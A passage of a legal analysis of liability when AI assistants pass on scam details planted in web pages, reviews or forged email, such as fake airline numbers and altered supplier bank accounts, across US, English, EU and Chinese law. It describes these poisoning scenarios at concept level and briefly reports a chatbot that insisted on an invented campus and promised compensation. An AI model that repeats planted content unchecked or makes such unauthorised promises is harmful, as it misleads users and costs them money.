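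A traveller who sued in New York would probably lose because the court would find no duty. The argument for treating the assistant as an adviser seems the better one when the question reveals a particular purchase, but a trial judge would have to depart from a long line of cases to accept it. The other two claimants have much stronger cases. The shop's chatbot deals with the shop's own customers about their own refunds, and the office assistant works for a single firm under a contract. An employee who asks where to send the next payment has also told the assistant what the transaction is.

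### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on false statements

English law has no similar line of cases about computerised news. The Taskforce's July 2026 statement is the fullest attempt to say how English judges might treat an assistant. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues limited the statement to harm that nobody intended. Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

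Negligent misrepresentation requires a statement by a person or on that person's behalf. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) argues that the traditional rules depend on human intention and agency, which autonomous systems call into question. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce found no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. In the Taskforce's view, a company that does not present a chatbot as speaking for it could still be liable if it expressly or impliedly represented that the chatbot's statements were true.

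Slaughter and May report that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. Providers of general assistants will rely on this qualification. It is sensible for a friend who forwards an answer from ChatGPT, but less convincing for the company that built the assistant, chose how it searches and promotes it as a way to get answers. A court could easily find that such a company has implied that users can rely on at least the simple facts.

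The traveller would also need to show a duty of care. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* summarises the Taskforce's January draft, which based this duty on an assumption of responsibility towards an identifiable person or group. Visitors to a website could count as such a group. The developer generally had to know that someone was likely to act on the information for a known purpose, but did not need to know about each user or answer. The Taskforce thought that the developer of a bespoke product was much more likely to be liable than the developer of a general model who did not know about the particular use.

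The office assistant falls between a bespoke product and a general model. Its deployer may not know that a particular firm will ask about bank details, but it sells the product to help with office work, which ordinarily includes paying suppliers. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that, according to the final statement, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A tool that reads all of a firm's email and answers any question about it is not especially narrow, but supplier fraud is easy to foresee.

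### What a careful deployer would check

A victim who establishes a duty must then show what the deployer did wrong. The Taskforce would look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, not in the false answer itself. A claimant would therefore have to prove more than in *Moffatt*, and an American case shows how a claimant can fail to do so.

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, a claim for damage to reputation. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, so Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court had to decide the ordinary tort questions. She ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

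Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes make false statements. In passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability. Walters also produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut that.

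A victim of a planted number can complain much more specifically that the assistant never compared the number with its other sources or the airline's own website. The deployer would struggle to call this check impractical, since Perplexity detected the conflicting numbers for Emirates. The victim could ask an expert to test how often the check would have caught the planted number and how often it would have blocked a genuine one.

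The date of the answer matters too, because courts judge care by what a defendant knew or should have known at the time. A deployer sued over an answer from early 2025 might say it had not expected scammers to target assistants, although impostor numbers had been a known problem in search for years. That excuse became hard to believe after *The Washington Post* reported Rivlin's experience in August 2025, and harder still after the Israeli researchers' report a year later. In a negligence claim, unlike under Section 230, the deployer's knowledge of the scam can help the victim a great deal.

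Goldman worries about using industry practice as the measure of care, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice itself. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), however, the owners of two tugs were held liable after losing barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every major assistant copied phone numbers from forums without checking them, a judge could still call the practice careless.

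A deployer that refused to give any number it could not confirm would withhold many correct ones. An airline has an official website and a few telephone lines, but a plumber may have only a listing on a third-party site. A court might therefore find that reasonable care requires close checking for airlines, banks and other businesses that scammers often impersonate, and much less for a local plumber.

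In the invoice case, the deployer can check the answer against the firm's own records. An assistant with access to past invoices could compare the new account with the old one, tell the employee that the details have changed and show the sender's full address, all without deciding whether the email is genuine. Reporting the new account without mentioning that it differs from the one on every earlier invoice looks careless, even if it is common practice in the industry.

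### Warnings, links and the user's own fault

Riehl did not believe ChatGPT's answer about Walters. He knew from experience that it could produce fiction, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings. According to a passage of the order quoted by AEI, ChatGPT had also replied that it could not open his link and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed. Within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false. Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, so it could not defame Walters.

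*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists this as one of three independent grounds for the ruling, along with the lack of fault and the lack of recoverable damages. Goldman notes that if general disclaimers alone were enough, nobody could win a defamation case over an AI system's mistakes. It is safer to read the ruling as one about a well-informed user who received several specific warnings and had doubts from the start.

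The traveller's case differs from Riehl's on almost all of these facts. The traveller believed the answer, acted on it and lost $1,800. The assistant did not say that it couldn't read its sources. It searched the web and displayed links, which suggests that it had checked. And there is nothing odd to notice in a phone number, whereas an accusation of embezzlement against someone Riehl knew of was surprising enough to make him check. A defendant will still cite *Walters* to argue that people know AI makes mistakes. That argument gets stronger as more people learn this, but weaker as assistants improve and people have less reason to expect a mistake.

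Winter's reasoning in *First Equity* gives deployers a better argument. He thought that users of a summary were best placed to weigh the risk of an error against the cost of reading the original, so they should bear the loss if they did not check. That makes sense for investors with more than $3 million in a bond whose full terms are in a prospectus. It makes less sense for a phone number, because the deployer's system has already retrieved several pages, can detect whether they conflict and can check a number once for everyone who asks. The traveller sees one sentence and perhaps a link to a page with the same false number.

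The deployer could still argue that the traveller should have gone to the airline's own website. That is reasonable advice, and some judges would consider the failure to follow it decisive. But the assistant is useful largely because it saves people from having to do that, as the Munich court observed of Google's summaries. The advice also assumes that the airline is easy to reach, and Hannon searched for a number only because her airline was not.

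Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises English businesses to tell users that a chatbot is AI, that its answers may be inaccurate and that its views are not those of the organisation. A more specific warning ought to carry more weight, because it would tell the traveller what could go wrong and how to avoid it. It could say, beside the number, that scammers plant false airline numbers and that the traveller should compare this one with the number on the ticket. A deployer would find it awkward to show that warning under a number it had just called official.

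Even if the traveller was entitled to rely on the answer, their own carelessness may reduce the damages. Aaron Hall's *Negligent Misrepresentation in Minnesota* lists comparative negligence, which divides responsibility by percentage, among the defences. English law allows a similar reduction. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route across soft tidal sands despite knowing the danger, then claims the cost of recovering the vehicle. A traveller who rings a plausible number knows of no such danger, but that might change during the call, for instance if the supposed airline asks for payment in gift cards.

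The Taskforce thought that commercial users were more likely than private ones to have their damages reduced. The firm in the invoice case is vulnerable to this because many businesses require staff to ring a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details, and that call would have prevented the whole $48,000 loss. The firm might answer that it bought the assistant to deal with its email and that the assistant hid the signs of forgery. A judge could accept this and still make the firm bear a large part of the loss.

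When the assistant is an agent that changes the account details and sends the money itself, no employee relies on a statement, so negligent misrepresentation does not fit. The firm would have to sue under its contract or argue that the deployer was negligent in letting the agent act as it did. Enyo Law report the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. Paying a forged invoice is foreseeable, but the firm's loss is purely financial, so the contract will probably matter more than a negligence claim.

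### When the scammer's crime breaks the chain

A claimant must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is usually easy to show if the assistant supplied the number that the victim called. But if the same number was also at the top of the ordinary search results, the deployer could argue that the victim would have found and called it anyway. A chat log showing the question and answer, followed by a phone record of a call a minute later, would be good evidence that the victim relied on the assistant, but it would not prove what the victim would otherwise have done.

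The deployer's more important defence is that a criminal, not the assistant, took the money. Deliberate crimes often break the chain of causation, so that an earlier careless act no longer counts as a legal cause. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who carelessly creates an opportunity for a crime can remain liable if they should have realised that somebody might take it. If the conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime, the crime does not excuse it. For example, a hotel that fails to repair the lock on a guest's door cannot use a burglar's crime as a defence.

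That rule favours the victims here. The main reason to check an airline's number before repeating it is that it may belong to a thief, so the theft is the harm the check should prevent. The scammer plants the number before the assistant answers, so that act cannot break the chain of causation between the answer and the loss. Only the fraud on the telephone comes afterwards, and it is the predictable result of sending someone to that number.

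English law is more cautious about holding one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. The Taskforce therefore thinks a company is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its AI unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that developers could be liable if they created a "source of danger".

These passages don't fit the airline case exactly, because they seem to be mainly about criminals who use an AI system as a tool, for example to write malicious software. The scammer in the airline case may never use the assistant. The traveller uses it in the ordinary way and gets a wrong answer. If a court does treat the planted page as misuse, the exception for preventable misuse would matter most, and the traveller's evidence about checking numbers would apply directly to it.

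Wording raises a similar question in the United States, where the White House recommended in March 2026 that states should not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran expects disputes about where a product's design ends and a third party's conduct begins. A law that used the White House's wording might not cover a scammer who only posts on a forum, but a defendant would certainly argue that it did.

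If the chain of causation is unbroken, the court must divide responsibility between the deployer, which can pay, and the scammer, who cannot be found. Suppose a jury in the airline case assigns 60% of the fault to the scammer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the traveller. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer owes $540 of the $1,800, and the traveller will probably never recover the scammer's $1,080. Where the deployer is also responsible for the scammer's share, it owes $1,620 and must try to recover the $1,080 from the scammer itself, with little hope of success.

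American states differ on which rule applies, and some do not let juries compare a careless defendant with a deliberate wrongdoer. The American Law Institute's later Restatement on dividing liability supports the larger award when the defendant's fault was a failure to protect someone from that specific deliberate wrong. This seems right for planted numbers, because otherwise the traveller would recover less as the jury placed more blame on the scammer, even if the deployer had ignored an obvious precaution. English law also normally makes each wrongdoer liable for all of a shared loss, less any reduction for the victim's own fault.

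### What the user agreed to

Deployers' terms of service usually disclaim accuracy, limit liability and set rules for disputes. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI described ChatGPT in that case as a private drafting tool, citing terms that gave users the rights to its output and made them "responsible" for it. That description may suit someone who asks for help with a speech, but not a traveller asking for a fact they do not know. A clause about who owns the output also does not settle who was careless in producing it.

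Terms bind only people who have agreed to them. American courts generally require reasonably clear notice of the terms and some action that shows acceptance, such as ticking a box when opening an account. A subscriber to a paid assistant has probably accepted terms in this way. Someone who uses a search engine without signing in may not have, and the deployer would then have to rely on the warning beside the answer.

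If the traveller did accept the terms, a cap on liability could make the claim almost worthless. American courts often enforce caps on liability for ordinary negligence but are much less willing to enforce them for gross negligence or deliberate harm. With a cap of $100, a traveller who proved every element of negligent misrepresentation would still lose $1,700.

English consumers have more protection, because a disclaimer like Heller's no longer works automatically. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor carelessly valued a modest house for a lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's disclaimer was unreasonable and could not defeat the buyer's claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term or notice does not bind a consumer, and a trader cannot completely exclude its duty to perform a paid service with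 reasonable care. A court would look at what the deployer promised as well as what it disclaimed. It might well uphold a prominent warning on a free service but reject an inconspicuous clause in the terms.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and they often prevent consumers from joining a class action. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in tax on a supposedly free phone, holding that federal law overrode a California rule protecting consumers' right to bring class actions. After that ruling, thousands of travellers who received the same planted number might each have to claim separately. Many clauses still allow consumers to use small claims courts, most of which can hear a claim for $1,800. In England, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000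 or less.

The firm in the invoice case gets little of this protection. Courts expect businesses to read their contracts, and in many American states a party cannot avoid its contract by suing in negligence for a financial loss that the contract covers. If the firm pays $3,000 a year for its office assistant and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, a court will probably award it no more than $3,000 of the $48,000. An English court could ask whether a limit in the deployer's standard terms was reasonable, but it would be less sympathetic to a company than to a house buyer. The firm's best chance of recovering more was to negotiate a higher limit for misdirected payments before it signed.

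## Product liability: is an answer a defective product?

To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a victim has to prove that the deployer was careless and owed a duty to people in the victim's position. Product liability can make both tasks easier. The maker of a defective product may have to pay anyone the defect injures, including people who bought nothing from it. In the United States, Tran explains, a claim that a chatbot was badly designed may also avoid both the First Amendment and Section 230, because it does not treat the output as speech.

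Product liability is a weaker route for victims of planted details than for many other victims. Courts have often refused to treat information as a product. Even when they accept that something is a product, the law usually compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and these victims have lost only money.

### Design, alternatives and warnings

If a car leaves the factory with a cracked brake line, that is a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is liable for a crash it causes even if its inspections were excellent. A planted phone number is not a manufacturing defect, because the assistant's software handled the scammer's page as it was built to. The traveller's complaint therefore has to be about the design.

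Many American states judge designs by a test from the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Someone who loses a finger to a table saw might propose a blade guard. The court would consider how many injuries the guard would prevent, what it would cost and how much it would hinder the work. Some states, including California, also let a claimant argue that a product was less safe than its ordinary users would expect.

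In a design-defect claim, the court asks whether the maker should have chosen another design. That is close to asking whether the maker was careless, even though lawyers call the liability strict. Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A claimant who cannot describe a workable alternative design will usually lose for much the same reason.

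A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The maker does not have to warn people about obvious dangers. A warning does not necessarily protect the maker from liability for a danger it could easily have removed by changing the design.

### Mushrooms, aviation charts and horseradish

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms they could eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. They lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). (The name has nothing to do with Judge Winter, who decided *First Equity*.)

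Judge Joseph Sneed said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but not the ideas and expression in it. He feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The readers suggested limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

The readers' better argument relied on aeronautical charts. In four decisions between 1981 and 1985, appeals courts had treated charts for pilots as products. One chart left out the highest land around a landing site, contrary to its own design standards. Sneed did not question those decisions, but he compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

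The distinction is imperfect, since a mushroom forager relies on a field guide much as a pilot relies on a chart, but it helps the traveller in the airline case. An assistant's long answer about how to argue with an airline resembles the encyclopedia. A phone number is more like a chart, because the caller acts on it rather than reading it for ideas. Making deployers liable for wrong phone numbers would hardly discourage anyone from sharing theories.

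Among the chart cases, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is especially close to the problem of planted details, because the error came from someone else. An aircraft crashed in Alaska while its crew was using a chart made by the company Jeppesen. The US government had designed the faulty landing procedure, and Jeppesen had turned the government's text into a chart. Jeppesen objected that it had reproduced the procedure accurately, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict against it because the company had made the information into a product of its own. An assistant that copies a planted number into its own answer does something similar. If anything, Jeppesen had a better excuse, since it had relied on the government rather than a stranger's forum post.

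Sneed also refused to make publishers warn readers that a book might contain errors. He reasoned that Putnam would have to check the whole encyclopedia to know which warnings to print. That objection is weaker for an assistant, because a deployer can warn users about phone numbers in general without checking any of them.

The EU's highest court reached a result similar to Sneed's in a case about horseradish. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. According to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*, the column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher under a 1985 directive that made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

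In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that false advice about horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object, and the court saw the advice as closer to a service, which the directive did not cover. National law might still make the publisher liable in some other way.

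Both disputes concerned printed text, and the paper doesn't affect what the text says. But an assistant's software selects the sources and generates the answer, so a fault in the software can make the answer wrong.

### Are chatbots products?

A Florida lawsuit gave an American court an early chance to consider that difference. A 14-year-old boy had killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with Character A.I., an app in which users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, for defective design, among other claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that its app was software rather than a tangible good. It also asked the court to treat the app as a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

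On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the design claim to continue. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), she accepted that the app was a product so long as the alleged defect arose from its design, but product liability would not apply to a complaint about the ideas and expression in the conversations. Her distinction resembles Sneed's, with the app's design in place of the paper and print.

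Conway was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect had caused the boy's death. Tran goes too far in writing that the court resolved the question "cleanly as a design defect". In July 2025, the court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The case then settled before any appeals court could consider it, as scenarica notes in *The Warning Label*, so other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

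She also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google had helped build its technology into the app. A model developer could face a similar claim in the retailer case. But the main fault there is that the shop or its supplier let the chatbot take refund numbers from customer reviews, and the model itself may not be defective.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as an extension of earlier social media rulings, in which courts had already looked at how a platform works rather than whether it is tangible. AI companies dispute that extension. Google argued in May 2026 that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits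 over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in the California Superior Court. Its name does not settle whether an answer is a defective product. An order of 3 February dealt with a petition to coordinate the claims. The claimants allege, among other things, that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. Their complaints, like the suits in Florida and the one against Google, involve death or danger to people's health and safety.

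A Chinese court has treated an assistant's answers as a service. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him the address of a campus that does not exist. Liang recounts in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that the chatbot stood by its answer, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

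The court dismissed the claim. Sixth Tone reports that because the court classified the content as a service rather than a product, the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused him actual harm. The lawyers Song and Wang explain that the company had done enough by using accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers might be wrong. Nor did the chatbot's promise bind the company. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* quotes the court's view that AI cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent". Neither side appealed. (Song and Wang date the judgment to December 2025, Liang to January 2026.)

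The model had invented the campus, so the court did not have to consider false information that a criminal had planted. The court's approach to fault would still matter to the traveller. If taking common industry measures is enough to avoid fault, the traveller would have to show that other assistants check airline numbers and this one did not.

### The airline case as a design claim

An American traveller could argue that the assistant's design is defective because it answers requests for contact details from whatever pages its search returns, including forums where anyone can post. The alternative design would be a directory of numbers that the deployer had confirmed with each company or taken from its official website. The assistant would use this directory whenever someone asked for a listed company's number. For any other company, it would link to the official site or say that it could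 not confirm a number.

The risk is easy to foresee after the incidents of 2025. The traveller would also have to show that a sensible directory would have included this airline. The Israeli researchers' findings would help, because the campaigns they found targeted only a few hundred well-known brands, so a fairly short list would cover many of the likely targets. The deployer could not defeat the claim by arguing that it is hard to verify every small business, such as a plumber.

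The deployer's expert would have better criticisms of the directory itself. Ovide's examples show that a tidy listing can be wrong too, and Seer's results suggest that companies' Google profiles often give different numbers from their customer service pages. Numbers also stop working, as Hannon found. For a company like Swiggy Instamart, the correct entry would be that it has no phone line. These criticisms show that a directory needs regular maintenance, but not that an open web search is just as safe, and the traveller only has to propose a reasonable improvement.

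Courts usually judge a design by what was possible when the maker sold or distributed the product. A saw manufacturer can therefore argue that nobody had invented the blade guard when it sold the saw. A deployer runs its assistant on its own computers and can change it overnight, so it would struggle to argue that the traveller was using an old version.

The deployer would probably rely on Conway's distinction. Garcia complained about features such as the lack of age checks, which could be a fault whatever the characters said. Using unvetted pages harms the traveller only because it leads to a false sentence, so the deployer could argue that the traveller is really complaining about the sentence. It could also try to bring back Section 230 by arguing that choosing pages is a publisher's work. The traveller would answer with the chart cases, in which courts treated Jeppesen's charts as products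 even though bad information was what made them dangerous. That seems a good answer for a phone number, though a judge who started from *Winter* could reject it.

A failure-to-warn claim would be simpler but probably weaker. The traveller would argue that a general notice about AI mistakes does not cover planted phone numbers, a danger an ordinary user would not think of. Even then, the deployer would argue that someone who had spent an hour trying to reach an airline would have ignored a more specific warning too.

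### When the only loss is money

Even if the traveller wins all of these arguments, a court will probably refuse to award the $1,800 under product liability, because losing money through an unwise payment is not physical harm. American courts developed the doctrine for people physically injured by products. The Restatement comment that Sneed quoted in *Winter* extends it to "physical harm" to land or belongings, such as damage from bad animal food or a weedkiller.

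The best-known statement of the economic loss rule, which makes the limit explicit, comes from *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Defective turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court held that they had no product liability claim, because a buyer whose product fails to work has not received what they bargained for, and buyers can protect themselves against that in their contracts. The ruling applied maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

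The Supreme Court's reasoning fits the invoice case much better than the airline case. A firm that buys an office assistant can negotiate over who pays for misdirected money, but the traveller may have used the assistant for free, with no chance to negotiate. The traveller's complaint also differs from the ship operators', since the traveller isn't asking for a better assistant or a refund of its price. A sympathetic judge might therefore decline to apply *East River*. The traveller would still need a rule that allows damages for purely financial harm, and ordinary product liability doesn't provide one.

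The rule separates damage to things from loss of money, and the traveller lost $1,800 through a payment that the traveller approved. The traveller could argue that the money was property and that the scammer took it, which is correct in everyday language. But if that counted as damage to property, so would almost any other financial loss, and the rule would have little effect.

In Florida, establishing that an AI assistant is a product could hurt the claimant. The state's Supreme Court held in *Tiara Condominium Association v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013) that the economic loss rule applies only to product liability cases. If a Florida traveller persuaded a judge to follow *Garcia* and call the assistant a product, the rule would therefore apply and defeat the claim. A claim for negligent misrepresentation avoids this problem, but the deployer can then rely on the cases that protect newspapers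 and stock tickers.

The type of loss can matter more than how serious the assistant's mistake was. Suppose a scammer plants a false number for a pharmacy instead of an airline, and a caller is physically injured after the person who answers tells them to take a dangerous dose. The assistant has made the same mistake, but this caller could at least bring a product claim because of the injury.

If the assistant in the invoice case sends the $48,000 itself, a court would more easily treat the assistant as a product, because the firm would be complaining about a malfunction in software that operates its bank account, not about text that someone read and acted on. The firm's loss would still be purely financial, so it would have to rely on its contract.

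### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 rules, treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An introductory paragraph keeps something like the *KRONE* distinction: information is not a product, so content such as e-books and media files falls outside the rules. An assistant's answer could be treated as software or as information. If the victim complains about how the system chooses its sources, the defect seems to be in the software.

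The directive may not help people who have already lost money. According to the European Parliament, it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Companies update assistants constantly, and a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, but a minor update probably won't.

The list of damage the directive covers is a bigger obstacle than the date. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the reform removed the old €500 threshold, so small claims are easier to bring. But according to an introductory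 paragraph of the directive, pure economic loss does not by itself lead to liability.

This could produce strange results. Suppose the impostor persuades a caller to install a program that empties their bank account and deletes their family photographs. The caller might recover the cost of restoring the photographs but not the stolen money. A victim who became clinically depressed after the fraud might have a claim for the illness and the earnings lost because of it. That claim would still exclude the stolen money, because losing it caused the illness rather than resulting from it.

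Two other provisions of the directive would have been very useful to the traveller, but they help only people whose damage is on the list. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the pages an assistant retrieved, and a company cannot reduce its liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. The firm in the invoice case cannot claim under the directive at all, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

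Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, victims there may have to rely on the old law for a while, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The new national laws will not help the traveller much, since the directive generally forbids countries to make its regime stricter or more lenient. Countries can still compensate financial losses under other laws, such as rules on misleading conduct like Australia's, which would suit the traveller's case in countries that have them.

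In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some cases, it would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Even if the proposal had passed, national law would still have determined which losses a victim could recover, so a German traveller would have had the same trouble.

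### American bills that would cover financial harm

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove the traveller's main difficulty. It classes AI systems as products and includes "financial or reputational injury" in its definition of harm. It adopts the reasonable alternative design test, except where a design is manifestly unreasonable, and also makes developers strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

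Under the bill, the traveller could propose the verified directory and ask for the $1,800. A clause in the terms that unreasonably limited the developer's liability would be unenforceable, so a $100 cap would probably fail. The traveller would still have to prove that the assistant was defective.

The bill's effect on the other victims is harder to predict. In the retailer case, a shop that uses a chatbot as its developer intended would normally not be liable. A judge would have to dismiss the shop from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. Feeding customer reviews to a chatbot built to read a shop's pages probably counts as intended use, even though the shop could have kept the reviews out. The firm in the invoice case may have no claim, because the bill's list of people who can sue names individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies. That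 omission may be a drafting mistake, since the bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer".

The bill has made little progress. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new bills that include company liability. Representative Lori Trahan already proposed one draft, the CLAIM Act, in October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That sounds more useful to an outsider harmed by someone else's AI agent than to the traveller, who used the assistant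 directly.

States could act sooner. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that a committee of the state's General Assembly approved a bill in October 2026 that would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots. But New Jersey's existing product liability statute defines harm in terms of injury and physical damage to property. Unless lawmakers also widen that definition, a New Jersey traveller could show that the chatbot was a defective product and still recover nothing.

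The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think it would work better than new rules. But existing product liability law gives a developer little reason to worry about a planted phone number, because the person who calls it usually loses only money. Relying on existing law may still be reasonable for AI systems that injure people.

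## Who carries the loss once money has moved

A scam victim usually asks their bank or card company for help long before thinking about a lawsuit, as Rivlin did. If the money does not come back, the victim bears the loss unless they win one of the claims already described. Whether it comes back depends mainly on who approved the payment and how they made it.

When a thief pays with stolen account details, the law generally makes the bank refund the money. But account holders have traditionally borne the loss from authorised payments, which are those they approved themselves, even if a fraudster deceived them. Planted details mostly lead to authorised payments, because the scammer persuades the victim to pay. Consumer NZ complained that if Google's AI Overviews helped a scam to succeed, the loss would fall on "the victim or the victim's bank". That fairly describes payment law in most countries,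 although they divide the loss between victim and bank very differently.

### Consumers in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover electronic payments from personal bank accounts. If a thief uses someone's debit card or login, the account holder is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss or theft. After that the limit rises to $500. An account holder who doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes from then on. The account holder's carelessness does not raise these limits.

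Suppose the impostor in the airline case persuades the traveller to read out a banking password and a security code, then logs in and takes $1,800. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, treats that transfer as unauthorised because the impostor obtained the login details by fraud. If the traveller is instead tricked into sending the money through the banking app, the Act does not require a refund. The rule therefore gives more protection to a traveller who reveals a password than to one who makes the transfer personally. The best defence of it is that a bank has some chance of noticing a stranger's login, whereas a deceived customer's login looks like any other.

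Since 2023, Zelle, a payment network owned by several large US banks, has required its members to refund victims of impostor scams that meet its criteria. This is a rule between the banks and doesn't give customers a legal right to a refund.

A credit card gives the traveller a much better chance of recovering the money. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50 and also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services that weren't delivered as agreed. Even though the traveller approved the charge, they have grounds to dispute it because the flight was never changed. They must write to the card company within 60 days of the first bill that shows the charge. The card company can then reclaim the money from the merchant's bank through a chargeback, a procedure under the card networks' rules. If the merchant has disappeared, the merchant's bank normally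 bears the loss, which seems reasonable because it agreed to process that merchant's payments.

The dispute is harder to win if the impostor does change the flight but charges $1,800 for something the airline would have done for $200. The traveller has received the service, so they have to argue that the seller lied about who it was. Debit card users can often get a chargeback too, but they depend more on the network's rules and the bank's willingness to help.

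A traveller who pays in cryptocurrency has the least chance of recovering the money, because no bank can reverse the transfer. If the traveller bought the coins with a card and disputes the charge, the exchange will say that it delivered what it sold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some cryptocurrency accounts but withdrew the proposal that May. Even if adopted, it would not have helped someone who approved the transfer.

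### When a business pays a forged invoice

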